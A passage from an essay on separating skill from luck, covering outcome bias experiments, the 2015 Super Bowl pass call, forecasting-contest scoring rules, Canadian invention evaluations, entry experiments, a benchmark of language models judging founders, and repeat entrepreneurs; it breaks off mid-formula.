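The early evidence was mixed. *Effects of Experimenter-Versus Self-Defined Reinforcement and Locus of Control upon Reinforcement Expectancies* (Williams, 1971) lists four studies in which success raised expectations more, and failure lowered them more, under skill conditions than under chance conditions. One was *Expectancy changes in skill and chance situations* (Phares, 1957). But another study found no difference while people were forming their expectations, and researchers used such different tasks and instructions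 that their results are hard to compare.

In Williams's own experiment, 160 people dropped a disc 40 times and tried to predict how it would land. Those in the skill condition expected more successes than those in the chance condition, both before the first drop and later. Because their expectations were higher from the start, the later difference doesn't by itself show that they revised them more. People who generally felt in control of their lives expected no more successes than people who did not.

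In *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, Weiner (1985) argues instead that expectations depend on whether the cause of a result seems likely to last. Ability lies in the person and lasts, while luck does neither, so comparing skill with chance doesn't show which of these differences affects expectations. Forsyth and McMillan describe a 1976 experiment by Weiner and two colleagues that separated them. After a success, people's expectations rose more if they thought the cause was stable, but whether they thought it lay in themselves made no difference. A later experiment, designed to correct faults in that one, partially supported both theories. In *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, a later review of his own field, Weiner calls the links between perceived causes and expectations "definitively replicable".

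The distinction matters in poker because success can have lasting causes other than skill. A player who thinks she won last month because her opponents were weak can reasonably expect to keep winning while they stay, without thinking any better of her own play. A player who thinks she won because she was unusually alert credits herself, but has less reason to expect to win again next month.

### Few results and slow feedback

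These studies suggest that when most people regard an activity as skilled, each result will probably change a person's expectations more than a result at roulette would, even if results come only once every few years. Someone who succeeds first and takes the credit may become confident long before the record justifies it, and a person who blames an early failure on a lack of ability may quit without finding out whether it was bad luck. These predictions go beyond the evidence, because no one in the experiments waited years between results.

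Even a perfect short record may be weak evidence of skill. If the better of two players had an advantage as small as in the online poker tournaments, a player who beat the other five times out of five would raise the probability that she was the better one from 50% to only 66%. Founders could stay optimistic about their own companies through many years of feedback this weak.

Poker players can partly make up for weak feedback by examining their decisions instead of their results. Palomäki and colleagues describe online forums where players post hands for others to analyse step by step, including hands they won but may have played badly. In one laboratory experiment, novices who practised basic strategy with this kind of feedback improved. A person who makes one large decision every few years has much less to review, and usually can't replay the decision to see how often the same choice would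 have worked.

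## A Super Bowl pass and a forecasting contest as tests of judgement

On February 1, 2015, the Seattle Seahawks were one yard from winning the Super Bowl, the final of American professional football. They trailed the New England Patriots 28–24 with 26 seconds left, so they needed a touchdown rather than a three-point kick. They had three attempts left to get the ball over the goal line, and almost everyone expected them to hand it to Marshawn Lynch, one of the best runners in the league. The Seahawks, coached by Pete Carroll, threw a short pass instead. Malcolm Butler, a rookie defender, intercepted it, and New England won.

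The next day's headlines called Carroll's decision to pass the worst play call in Super Bowl history. Annie Duke, who won more than $4 million in poker tournaments, opens *Thinking in Bets* (2018) by defending it. She argues that Carroll made a good decision that had a bad result, and that his critics looked only at the result. Poker players call this mistake "resulting", and psychologists call it outcome bias. It means rating a decision by its result instead of by what the person could have known when making it.

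### What Seattle could do in 26 seconds

The clock stops when nobody catches a pass, but it keeps running when defenders stop a runner, unless the team calls a timeout. Seattle had only one left. According to Grantland's *Super Bowl Wrap-up*, if Seattle had run first and failed, it would have had to call its timeout with about 22 seconds left and then pass, because a second failed run would probably have left no time for another play. If it had thrown an incomplete pass first, it could have run, called the timeout and run again.

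Either way, Seattle could fit in one pass and two runs, so the real choice was which to try first. Anderson (2026), in *Should the Seahawks Have Run?*, compares the two orders with round numbers that he chose as plausible. A run scores 60% of the time, fails 35% and loses the ball 5%. A pass scores 45% of the time, falls incomplete 40%, ends in an interception 5%, and leads to a sack (a tackle of the passer, which keeps the clock running) 10%. Seattle's chance of still scoring is 69% after a failed run or a sack and 81% after an incomplete pass, so its total chance is

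- 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.69 = 84.15% if it runs first
- 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.69 = 84.30% if it passes first.

The difference is much too small to settle with invented inputs. Anderson writes that passing first remains better until the interception rate reaches 7% or 8%, but in his own results the crossover is at about 5.3%.

Real rates are available from earlier games. Goldner (2015), in *There Was a 3.1% Chance of an Interception*, and Grantland give these figures for plays from the one-yard line:

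| Period | Runs that scored | Passes that scored | Passes that lost the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 season, before the Super Bowl (Grantland) | 57.8% | 61.1% | 0 of 108 |
| Five seasons (Grantland) | 54.1% | 50.1% | 1.9% |
| Since 2000 (Goldner) | 53.9% | 48.3% | 3.1% (interceptions only) |

Duke writes that defenders had intercepted none of 66 such passes that season and about 2% over the previous 15 seasons. But 66 was the number of touchdowns, and there were 108 passes. Even no interceptions in 108 passes is weak evidence of safety, because if the true rate were 2%, about one season in nine would have none.

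With Grantland's five-season rates and Goldner's sack rate of 4.4%, Anderson's method gives Seattle an 87.4% chance of scoring if it passes first and 86.8% if it runs first. Raising the interception rate to 3.1% puts running first ahead by 0.1 percentage points. A better runner has little effect on the comparison, because he would still get two attempts after an incomplete pass.

### The case against the pass

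Goldner thinks Seattle probably should have run, and estimates that running would have raised its chance of winning by about 5.6%. But 5.6 points is exactly the gap between the success rates of runs and passes in his data, so the estimate seems to leave out the two attempts Seattle would still have had if the play failed.

Grantland makes a stronger case against the pass by looking at the two teams. New England had the league's worst defence against runs in short-yardage situations, and Seattle had the second-best attack. Seattle's receivers were weak, and the one Carroll's staff chose as the target had caught 18 passes in four seasons, so the risk of an interception may have been higher than the league-wide rate. The evidence for passing is that Lynch had succeeded on only 5 of his 12 attempts from one yard out over three seasons, though 12 attempts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

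Carroll's explanations also varied. Grantland reports that after the game he described the pass as a way to use up a play against a defence set up to stop a run, and points out that throwing the ball away would have been a safer way to do this. *Pete Carroll concedes 'worst result of a call ever'* reports that he planned one pass to avoid leaving New England time to reply, with runs to follow if it failed. In 2023 he told former players that the team had to throw once to have time for every attempt (Sports Illustrated, 2023). The last reason is the best one, but he gave it eight years after the game, so it may not have been why he chose to pass.

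All these calculations also assume the defence won't adapt, but a team that always runs from the one-yard line is easier to stop. The best strategy is to be unpredictable, which means sometimes choosing the play that looks worse on average. The economist Justin Wolfers used game theory to defend the pass as rational (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2015).

The choice between passing and running was probably close. That is enough to refute the headlines, but it doesn't show that Carroll made an especially good decision. Even if Goldner's estimate of 5.6 percentage points is right, the mistake was small compared with the effect of the interception, which raised New England's chance of winning from 12% to 99%, according to Grantland.

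The result also protected New England's coach, Bill Belichick, from criticism. He had let the clock run before the pass, although a timeout would have left his team about 50 seconds to answer a touchdown instead of about 15. But at least one analyst argued that the mistake was Belichick's, according to Econlib (2015).

Duke also finds "resulting", or judging a decision by its outcome, in business. She asks executives to describe their best and worst decisions of the past year, and reports that they always describe their best and worst results. One chief executive said his worst decision was firing his company's president, because sales had since fallen and two replacements had done badly. Before the firing, he had compared the company with its competitors, hired a coach for the president and considered dividing the job. The other executives agreed that the decision had been reasonable. But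 they had heard only his account, so they could not rule out a mistake that he had left out.

### Experiments on outcome bias

We can't tell how much the result of the Super Bowl pass changed people's opinions, because nobody saw the same pass succeed. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) compared people's opinions of identical decisions described with different outcomes.

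In one case, a 55-year-old man has stopped work because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Twenty students rated this decision and others on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average rating was 0.70 higher when the decision turned out well than when it turned out badly. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

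A later experiment used bets settled by a fair roulette wheel, which ruled out hidden medical knowledge. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 participants rated taking the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the sure $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

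In the last experiment, outcome bias led people to prefer the worse decision-maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the student making the choices drew first from the unknown deck and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer reds, but not after a red one. Among participants told that both cards were black and lost, 3 became more willing to let the student choose again and 12 became less willing. Among those told that both cards were red and won, 13 became more willing and only 1 became less willing.

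*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are larger than in the 1988 study, perhaps because the students in that study saw both endings and often repeated their earlier rating.

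Most people in the replication, unlike the students in 1988, thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it should not, and even they rated successful decisions higher than unsuccessful ones (1.71 against 0.96). The others may have rated successful decisions higher because they had a different idea of what makes a decision good, not because they failed to follow their own standard.

Recent work extends the finding from decisions to performance. Hong and Henrich (2026) report in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* that people in experiments underestimated chance and so attributed both success and failure too much to skill and effort.

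### Lucky goals and narrow defeats

Professionals make similar mistakes when their own results depend on the judgement. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) covers shots in football (soccer) that hit the post or crossbar. Some go in and others bounce away, although the players have done almost exactly the same thing. The data included more than 13,000 shots, of which 10,679 stayed out, according to Gauriot and Page's article in The Conversation.

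On average, the players who scored off the post performed no better than those who didn't, which supports treating the difference as luck. But the scorers got significantly more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans (University of Technology Sydney, 2019). A lucky goal helped most when it decided the match or when the scorer was not yet established in the team.

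The ratings are ambiguous, since a journalist may want to credit a player for the goal itself. Playing time is better evidence, because a manager choosing a team should care about how players will perform next. But some managers might pick a recent scorer to please the crowd, or because they expect the goal to raise his confidence.

In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2014), Lefgren, Platt and Price found that professional basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow or expected. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as one that wins by one point, so the two results should have nearly the same effect on the coach's plans. Price, in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, reports a 17% increase in changes to the starting line-up after a loss, based on more than 20,000 games. An earlier version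 of the paper (2011) found the same pattern among American football coaches.

Coaches also reacted to opponents' free throws, which the defending team can't influence. Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014) reports that a coach was half a percentage point more likely to change his line-up if opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%. That effect is small, but the total effect of overreacting may be larger. The economists' model implies that hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team each season, according to BYU, where they worked.

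### How much one bad result should count

It is sometimes right to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that the decision maker may have known things that the judge doesn't, and that a bad outcome is then evidence that those things were unfavourable. A judge who knows only that a space shuttle exploded can reasonably suspect bad decisions. Outcomes are especially useful when people have a reason to hide what they knew.

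Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The odds that a decision was good, after a failure, are the odds before it multiplied by

P(failure | good decision) / P(failure | bad decision).

Suppose a fan thinks Carroll's pass is equally likely to have been a good call, which gave Seattle a 13% chance of losing, or a bad one, which gave it a 19% chance. Seattle's loss changes the odds that the call was good from 1:1 to 13:19, so the probability falls from 50% to 41%. A fan who was 90% sure beforehand that the call was good should still be 86% sure after the loss.

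The interception is stronger evidence than the loss alone. If its probability was 2% for a good call and 4% for a bad one, a fan who was 50% confident that the call was good should drop to 33% after seeing it. But someone who already knew the true chance of an interception would learn nothing about the call from seeing one. In the operation case, participants knew that 8% of patients died, so the man's death should not have changed their ratings. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that some participants may not have believed they had all the relevant information.

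Suppose instead that careful engineers have one accident in 1,000 flights and careless ones have one in 50. An accident then lowers the probability that the engineers were careful from 50% to about 5%, while a safe flight raises it only to 50.5%. Accidents justify an inquiry because they are much more common after bad decisions than after good ones. Even a terrible outcome is weak evidence of a bad decision if good decisions lead to it almost as often as bad ones do.

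Weak evidence adds up. Five losses like Seattle's, each after the same kind of call, would lower the fan's probability from 50% to 13%. No coach gets to make the same call in five Super Bowls, but a forecaster can make hundreds of predictions.

### The Brier score

The mathematics department at the University of York has run prediction contests for football's World Cup and European Championship since 2010. Entrants give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in each match. Niall MacKay, who won the first contest, explains the scoring in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025).

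York first used the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between each probability and what happened. MacKay puts a minus sign in front, so higher scores are better and zero is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, the score is −(*X* − *q*)², where *q* is the forecast and *X* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't.

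The rule is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best average score by giving the probabilities they believe. If the true probability is *p*, the score splits into three parts:

−(*X* − *q*)² = −*p*(1 − *p*) + (2*q* − 1)(*X* − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The first part is unavoidable uncertainty, which adds a penalty of 0.25 per question even for a perfect forecaster when events are as unpredictable as coin tosses. The second is luck, which averages zero. The third is the forecaster's error.

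Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening and someone forecasts 60%. She loses 0.25 points to uncertainty and 0.01 to her error, and luck adds or subtracts 0.10, ten times as much as the error. Her score is −0.16 if the event happens and −0.36 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster would say 50% and score −0.25 either way.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so forecasters must look for errors in groups of predictions. Suppose it rains on half of 100 days. A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 50 of the days, and it rains on 40 of them. She gives 20% on the other 50, and it rains on 10. Her average score is −0.16, compared with −0.25 for someone who always says 50%. If she had said 100% and 0% instead, she would have told wet days from dry ones equally well, but overconfidence would have lowered her average score by 0.04, to −0.20.

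### How many questions the better forecaster needs

A forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off on even-chance events scores 0.01 worse on average than a perfect forecaster, however many questions they answer. By the square-root law, the standard deviation of luck in her average score over *n* questions is 0.1/√*n*. After 100 questions, this is also 0.01, so she still has about a 16% chance of being ahead. After 400 questions, her chance is about 2%.

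Smaller errors take many more questions to detect. For events with a probability near one half, the perfect forecaster's advantage over *n* questions, divided by the standard deviation, is the size of the error times √*n*. Someone who is 5 points off therefore needs 1,600 questions to fall two standard deviations behind the perfect forecaster, and someone who is 2 points off needs 10,000.

Comparing two real forecasters does not require knowing the true probabilities. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the difference between their average scores after 100 questions has a standard deviation from luck of at most 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is good evidence that one is better. This holds only if the questions are independent, and questions that all depend on the same election or recession are not.

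The 2010 World Cup had only 64 matches. MacKay won the forecasting contest with an average score of −0.298, compared with −0.333 for giving every result an equal chance. But he beat the runner-up, who had copied bookmakers' odds, by only 0.002. MacKay concludes that he probably got lucky, and that even the top 15 to 20 entrants could be ranked only to within about three to five places.

He did much worse in later contests. We would expect some decline from regression to the mean, but his rivals had also started using better data, so his results don't separate the two causes. Testing for persistence would require many entrants who competed repeatedly. Suppose skill gives their average scores a standard deviation of 0.01, and luck adds 0.1 per question. The correlation between two contests would be about 0.39 with 64 questions each and 0.80 with 400. Rankings would therefore change considerably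 from one World Cup to the next even if entrants really differed in skill.

### Why a single prize rewards overconfidence

A proper score encourages honesty only if the reward rises in proportion to the score, which isn't the case when only first place wins a prize. Suppose a forecaster is 0.10 behind the leader with one yes-or-no question left. The leader will say 50%, and the forecaster believes the true chance is 60%. If she says 60%, she can gain at most 0.09 on the leader, so she can't win. If she says 100%, she gains 0.25 when the event happens, so she has a 60% chance of the prize. Her expected score on the question falls from −0.24 to −0.40, but that doesn't matter to her if she only wants the prize.

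Leaders have the opposite incentive. Near the end of the 2010 contest, MacKay was beating his head of department and gave more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. These probabilities were almost the same as the bookmakers' odds his rival was using.

MacKay proposes collecting all the forecasts before the contest starts, so that nobody can react to the rankings. A large field of inaccurate forecasters would still have an advantage over a single accurate one. Suppose ten people are each 10 percentage points off on all 64 even-chance questions, too high on some and too low on others, independently. Each has about a 19% chance of beating a perfect forecaster. The chance that at least one does is 88%, so the perfect forecaster would usually lose the prize to someone worse.

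After 2014 the York contest switched to the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual result. A forecaster who gives a result no chance scores minus infinity if it happens. Some players still gave one result a 100% chance in the last few matches, and finished with a score of minus infinity.

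## Canadian inventions graded before they reached the market

Between 1976 and 2000, the Inventor's Assistance Program in Waterloo, Ontario, graded more than 13,000 inventions before they reached the market. Researchers later telephoned samples of the inventors to find out what had happened, which allowed them to check the grades as forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Entrepreneurship* (2012), an article for people choosing a career, uses the results to argue that starting a company is like poker rather than roulette.

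### How the analysts graded an idea

Most clients were private individuals, and many had ideas for consumer goods. *Innovation Exit* (Åstebro and Simons, 2003) mentions a milk container, a toilet tissue holder and padding for hockey players' T-shirts. An evaluation cost C$262 in 1995, according to *Profitable Advice* (2001), and fees covered about half of the programme's costs.

The inventor filled in a questionnaire and could add sketches, test reports or patent applications. An analyst, usually an engineer, then spent five to seven hours on the idea, comparing it with similar ones in the programme's files. The analyst rated the idea "very good", "moderate" or "critical flaw" on each of 37 criteria, including technical feasibility, production cost, demand, competition and legal protection (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007, *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial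 Success*).

The analysts had no formula for turning these ratings into a grade. A critical flaw usually led to a D, typically for products too similar to existing ones, or an E, typically for technical faults that the analysts thought nobody could correct. Otherwise, the analyst weighed the good points against the bad and agreed on a grade with colleagues at a meeting.

### How many inventions reached the market

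In 1996, researchers from the University of Waterloo surveyed people who had used the programme up to 1993. They got answers from 1,095 inventors, about 75% of those they could reach. They asked each inventor whether they had ever started selling the invention or an improved version of it, so even tiny sales counted as reaching the market.

Thomas Åstebro and Yigal Gerchak published the best-known results in *Profitable Advice*, and 80,000 Hours reproduces their table. The programme's chief executive had already presented a different count from the same survey in Cummer's *Commercializing Inventions* (1998). The table below gives both counts. Its fifth column shows the 2001 sales divided by the number of inventors who carried on.

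| Grade | Inventions | Inventors who carried on | Reached the market (2001 count) | Reached the market, among those who carried on | Reached the market (1998 count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended | 24 | 91% | 12 (50%) | 55% | 6 (25%) |
| B: may go forward, but needs more data | 45 | 84% | 7 (15.6%) | 19% | 5 (11%) |
| C: go forward, modest returns likely | 204 | 81% | 32 (15.7%) | 19% | 33 (16%) |
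| D: doubtful, not recommended | 657 | 51% | 24 (3.7%) | 7% | 27 (4%) |
| E: stop | 163 | 47% | 0 | 0 | 3 (2%) |

The two counts differ most for the highest and lowest grades. The researchers checked claims of a sale with follow-up questions, which might explain why E-grade successes fell from three to zero, but not why A-grade successes doubled. The well-known figures of 50% for A and zero for E are therefore less certain than they look.

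Combining the grades into two groups gives a more reliable result. In the 2001 count, 19% of inventions graded A, B or C reached the market, compared with 3% of those graded D or E. In the 1998 count, the figures were 16% and 4%. If the grades had been unrelated to success, the 273 inventions in the top three grades would have been expected to have about 19 successes, with a standard deviation of 3.6. They had 51 in the 2001 count, almost nine standard deviations more than expected, and 44 in the 1998 count, seven standard deviations more.

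No analyst could sort roulette bets this way, because nothing known before the spin makes one number more likely than another. But the survey doesn't show that the successful inventors were skilled. The analysts avoided personal contact with them and mainly judged their ideas, which is like looking at a poker player's cards without watching her play. Coming up with a good idea may take skill, luck or both. To find out which, researchers would have to follow the same people through several inventions.

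### Whether the grades changed the results

The grades may have caused some of the results they predicted. An inventor who gives up after getting an E can't sell anything, so even random grades would have predicted sales if people had followed the advice. Cummer reports that among 628 inventors whose ideas never reached the market, 44% gave the programme's recommendation as a reason.

Looking only at people who carried on removes part of this effect. In the whole sample, inventions graded C reached the market 4.3 times as often as those graded D, but among inventors who carried on, they did so 2.7 times as often. In the 2001 count, none of the roughly 77 people who carried on after receiving an E made a sale. If they had succeeded as often as those who carried on after a D, five or six would have made one.

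A good grade could also have made inventors work harder or helped them raise money. Åstebro and Koehler cite a statistical analysis which found that this effect was small and that inventors' efforts depended mostly on the quality of their ideas. But the analysis relied on an estimate of that quality, so an experiment that withheld grades from some inventors at random would give a clearer answer.

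### Accuracy when most inventions fail

Åstebro and Koehler compared two later groups. Among 559 inventions from 1989 to 1993, 30% of those graded A, B or C reached the market, compared with 4% of the rest. Among 465 from 1994 to 2001, the figures were about 18% and 7%. The second group's grades still beat chance by more than three standard deviations, but they separated good ideas from bad less well. By then the analysts gave a D to 82% of inventions and an A to only two, neither of which sold.

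The 1989–93 group included 28 inventions graded A, but the full survey in the table above had only 24, even though it covered a longer period. The programme had changed its rating scale over the years, so the researchers presumably converted the old ratings into letters differently. This is another reason not to rely on the exact success rate for A.

If a grade of A, B or C counts as a prediction that the invention will sell, the analysts were right about 441 of the 559 inventions, or 79%. Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about 499, or 89%, because only 11% of the inventions succeeded. But that person would have missed all 60 successes, while the analysts identified 45. The analysts also predicted success for 103 inventions that failed, so about 70% of their positive predictions were wrong.

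*The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, by Åstebro and Elhedhli, describes a rule that counts an idea's good and bad points. The rule correctly predicted success or failure in 86% of new cases. If about nine in ten of those inventions failed, always predicting failure would have been more accurate.

Åstebro and Koehler also conclude that the analysts were too optimistic because they concentrated on each idea and neglected the base rate. Their evidence is indirect, because the analysts gave grades rather than probabilities. The researchers modelled how likely an analyst was to give each idea an A, B or C, and treated that as the analyst's estimate of its chance of reaching the market. But an analyst could be certain that an idea deserved a C without being certain that it would sell.

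### What inventors earned

*The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003) found that 60% of the 75 inventions that reached the market lost money, so about 30 of the 1,091 inventors in the sample, or fewer than 3%, made a profit. The median return for those 75 inventions was −7%, but six returned more than 1,400%.

These few successes raised the average return on all the inventions, treated as a single investment, to 11.4% a year before tax. That was better than a safe investment but worse than the long-run return on high-risk securities or early-stage venture capital funds. An inventor usually has only one idea, so the average is a poor guide to what any one of them could expect to earn.

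The grades predicted profits as well as sales. Among inventions that sold, according to Åstebro and Koehler, the median return was 26% for those graded A or B, −13% for those graded C and −28.5% for those graded D. Most inventors who carried on after a D failed to sell anything, and most of those who did sell lost money.

### Why inventors ignored bad grades

Even so, 47% of inventors with an E and 51% of those with a D carried on. Cummer writes that the centre discussed giving firmer advice but worried that people who stopped would miss lessons they could use later.

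*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (2007) found that 29% of inventors kept spending money and 51% kept spending time after being advised to stop. The study used a survey of 820 inventors and 300 other Canadians (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014, *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*). The inventors were more likely than the others to overestimate their scores on a general knowledge test, and were more optimistic about life in general. Of these two traits, only optimism was related to carrying on. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after being advised to stop.

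Inventors who had already spent more were also more likely to continue. The researchers interpret this as sunk-cost bias, letting money already spent affect a new decision. But an inventor who has paid for a working prototype may need less money to finish, so continuing could make more sense for her than for a beginner. In *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, a thesis on clients of the same programme, Adomdza found that the illusion of control also contributed, and that people who had invested more time gave the advice less weight.

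AlphaGalileo's *Want Entrepreneurs to Work Harder?* (2026) reports a study in which entrepreneurs became more committed to their businesses when told they would fail. One of the researchers suggests that people who identify with their business can take such a forecast almost as a personal attack.

### Entering a market because it rewards skill

People may also start businesses because they think they are better than their competitors. In a survey of about 3,000 entrepreneurs that Åstebro and colleagues cite, a third rated their own chances of success at 10 out of 10, but gave similar businesses much lower odds. Such surveys can't show whether these people overrated their skill or were just optimistic.

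Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo designed an experiment in 1999 to separate skill from chance. In each round, students decided whether to enter a market that had room for only a few successful firms. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, the other entrants lost $10 each, and anyone who stayed out neither gained nor lost money. The ranking was random in some rounds and based on the entrants' scores in a trivia quiz in others.

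More students entered when the ranking depended on skill. Innovation Growth Lab summarises the results:

| Entrants' combined result | Random ranking | Ranking by skill |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a profit | 77% | 40% |
| Rounds with a loss | 6% | 42% |
| Average profit per round | $16.87 | −$1.56 |

Each unsuccessful entrant reduced the combined profit by $10, so the difference of about $18 means nearly two more people entered in an average round. The students correctly predicted that too many people would enter the skill rounds, but many entered anyway, apparently because they expected to beat the others.

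The problem was worse when people had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. As Collins explains in *Overconfidence*, they seem to have forgotten that their rivals had also volunteered because they thought they were good. Camerer and Lovallo call this "reference group neglect". A strong amateur poker player makes the same mistake if she enters a tournament because she beats her friends, without considering who else will enter.

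Overconfidence may explain only part of the difference. Entrants in the skill rounds roughly broke even as a group, while those in the random rounds left nearly $17 of profit that others could have claimed. So some students may have been reluctant to bet on pure chance, or have enjoyed testing their abilities, without overrating themselves.

Later experiments also limit the finding. Collins describes a 2007 study by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered those that looked hard. People seem to give too much weight to their own ability to do a task and too little to the fact that others find it just as easy or hard. An industry that looks difficult might therefore attract too few founders.

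In another study that Åstebro and colleagues describe, Chinese entrepreneurs and a comparison group did a similar task. The entrepreneurs were more willing to enter when success depended on skill, but on average they did not overestimate how they would rank, so they may simply have liked competing. Åstebro and colleagues also point out that people who know little about their rivals can reasonably think they are above average.

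### Experts who could not pick winners

Other experts have done worse than the Waterloo analysts. In an experiment from 2000 that Åstebro and Koehler describe, 51 experienced venture capitalists predicted the success of early-stage companies. Their average accuracy ranged from 17% to 40%. A simple model that gave equal weight to each piece of information reached 60%, which only one of the 51 matched.

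David McKenzie and Dario Sansone studied a business plan competition in Nigeria and found that the judges' scores did not predict firms' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. A few facts about the entrepreneurs, such as their age and line of business, had some predictive power. Machine learning did not noticeably improve on simple models, and no method predicted these outcomes well.

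The Waterloo analysts may have had an easier task than venture capitalists and competition judges. Anyone could pay for an evaluation, so the analysts saw many products that already existed or could not work. Venture capitalists and judges often choose among proposals that have already passed some screening. Luck then accounts for more of the difference in results, as it does in a tournament for strong players only.

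### Language models as judges of founders

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 9,000 anonymised profiles of founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. Each profile described the founder's education, jobs and earlier companies. A founder counted as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or listed on a stock market at a value above that. A founder counted as unsuccessful if the company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start but, within eight years, was not sold or listed and raised no substantial further funding.

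A company sold for $100 million seems to fit neither definition. Leaving out such middling results would make the test easier than an investor's real choice.

The table covers five of the models. Precision is the share of a model's chosen founders who succeeded, and recall is the share of all successful founders that the model chose. The last column applies Bayes' rule with a more realistic base rate.

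| Model | Precision in the test | Recall | Precision if 1.9% of founders succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 2.7% |

GPT-4o scored best overall on a measure that weights precision more than recall. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision, but it picked only about 42 of the 9,000 founders, and 24 of those it picked succeeded.

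In the researchers' test, 9% of the founders were successful, although the researchers put the real figure at 1.9%. At the real rate, 190 of 10,000 founders would succeed, and GPT-4o would pick about 31 of them. It wrongly picked 3.9% of the unsuccessful founders in the test, so it would also pick about 383 of the 9,810 who failed. Only about 7.4% of its 414 picks would be successful.

That is still better than the 5.6% that Chen and colleagues report for leading venture capital firms, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Investors can back only companies that they hear about and that accept their money, while a model can pick anyone in the dataset.

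The models might also have recognised founders whose later success was in their training data. To prevent this, the researchers removed names, places and dates and made other details less precise. They then asked models to identify 300 successful founders. A model without internet access named 17.2% of them from the original profiles and 1.3% from the anonymised ones. A model that could search the web named 77.0% and 15.1%.

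Recognising even a few founders could affect the results, because some models picked so few. In the main test, o3 correctly picked only 7.0% of the successful founders, and in a further check it identified 4.3% of 300 founders. Chen and colleagues found no explicit identifications in the models' answers. But when they gave o3 less thoroughly anonymised profiles, it picked 20.6% of the successful founders, and they suspect that recognition was the main reason for the increase.

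A model can also benefit from hindsight without recognising anyone, and removing names doesn't prevent this. If it was trained on text written after 2018, that text may include which industries did well after 2012, which an investor in 2012 could not have known.

Studies that train their own models on company databases can have a similar fault called look-ahead bias, the use of information from after the supposed forecast date. *What Matters Most?* (Jafari, Mobini Dehkordi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 such studies and named this bias as a problem in the field. Useful predictors in these studies included total funding, number of employees and social media followers. A successful company gains all three as it grows, so a database that records their current values partly reveals which companies succeeded. The Waterloo grades avoid this problem because the analysts recorded them before anyone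 knew which inventions would sell.

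## Founders who start a second company

Researchers can test for skill in founders who start more than one company by checking whether those who succeeded the first time do better than others the next time. The Waterloo records did not allow this test.

### Success rates on first and later companies

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) covers 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had raised venture capital (money invested in young companies in return for shares). Most of the companies entered the database between 1986 and 2000. A company counted as a success if it had gone public (sold its shares on a stock market) or filed to do so by December 2007. The results were similar when companies bought by other companies also counted as successes.

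Only 708 of the founders appeared more than once, and together they started 1,037 later companies. Founders' first companies succeeded 25.3% of the time, compared with 29.1% for later ones. The economists then adjusted for industry, year, location, the company's stage of development and the experience of its investors. In the company rows of the table, a company is in the last column if at least one of its founders had a previous success.

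| Comparison | New founders | Founders who had failed | Founders who had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder by founder | 20.9% | 21.8% | 30.3% |
| Company by company | 17.1% | 21.3% | 30.7% |
| Company by company, with the same investor | 17.5% | 18.7% | 28.9% |

The 2006 version, *Skill vs. Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, put the chance of success at 18% for first-time founders, 20% for those who had failed before and 30% for those who had succeeded before. It attributed much of founders' success to skill. The 2010 version is more cautious and says a successful founder may do better next time because other people are more willing to help.

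In the founder-by-founder comparison, founders who had succeeded before had a success rate 8.4 percentage points higher than founders who had failed before. The standard error was about 2.9 points, so the true difference could be from about 3 to 14 points.

### What the rates imply about ability

Suppose founders differ in their chances of success, and each founder's chance stays the same from one company to the next. Call the average chance *m* and the variance of the chances *V*. Founders with high chances are more likely to succeed the first time, so the successful group contains more than its share of them. The average chance in that group is

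*m* + *V*/*m*,

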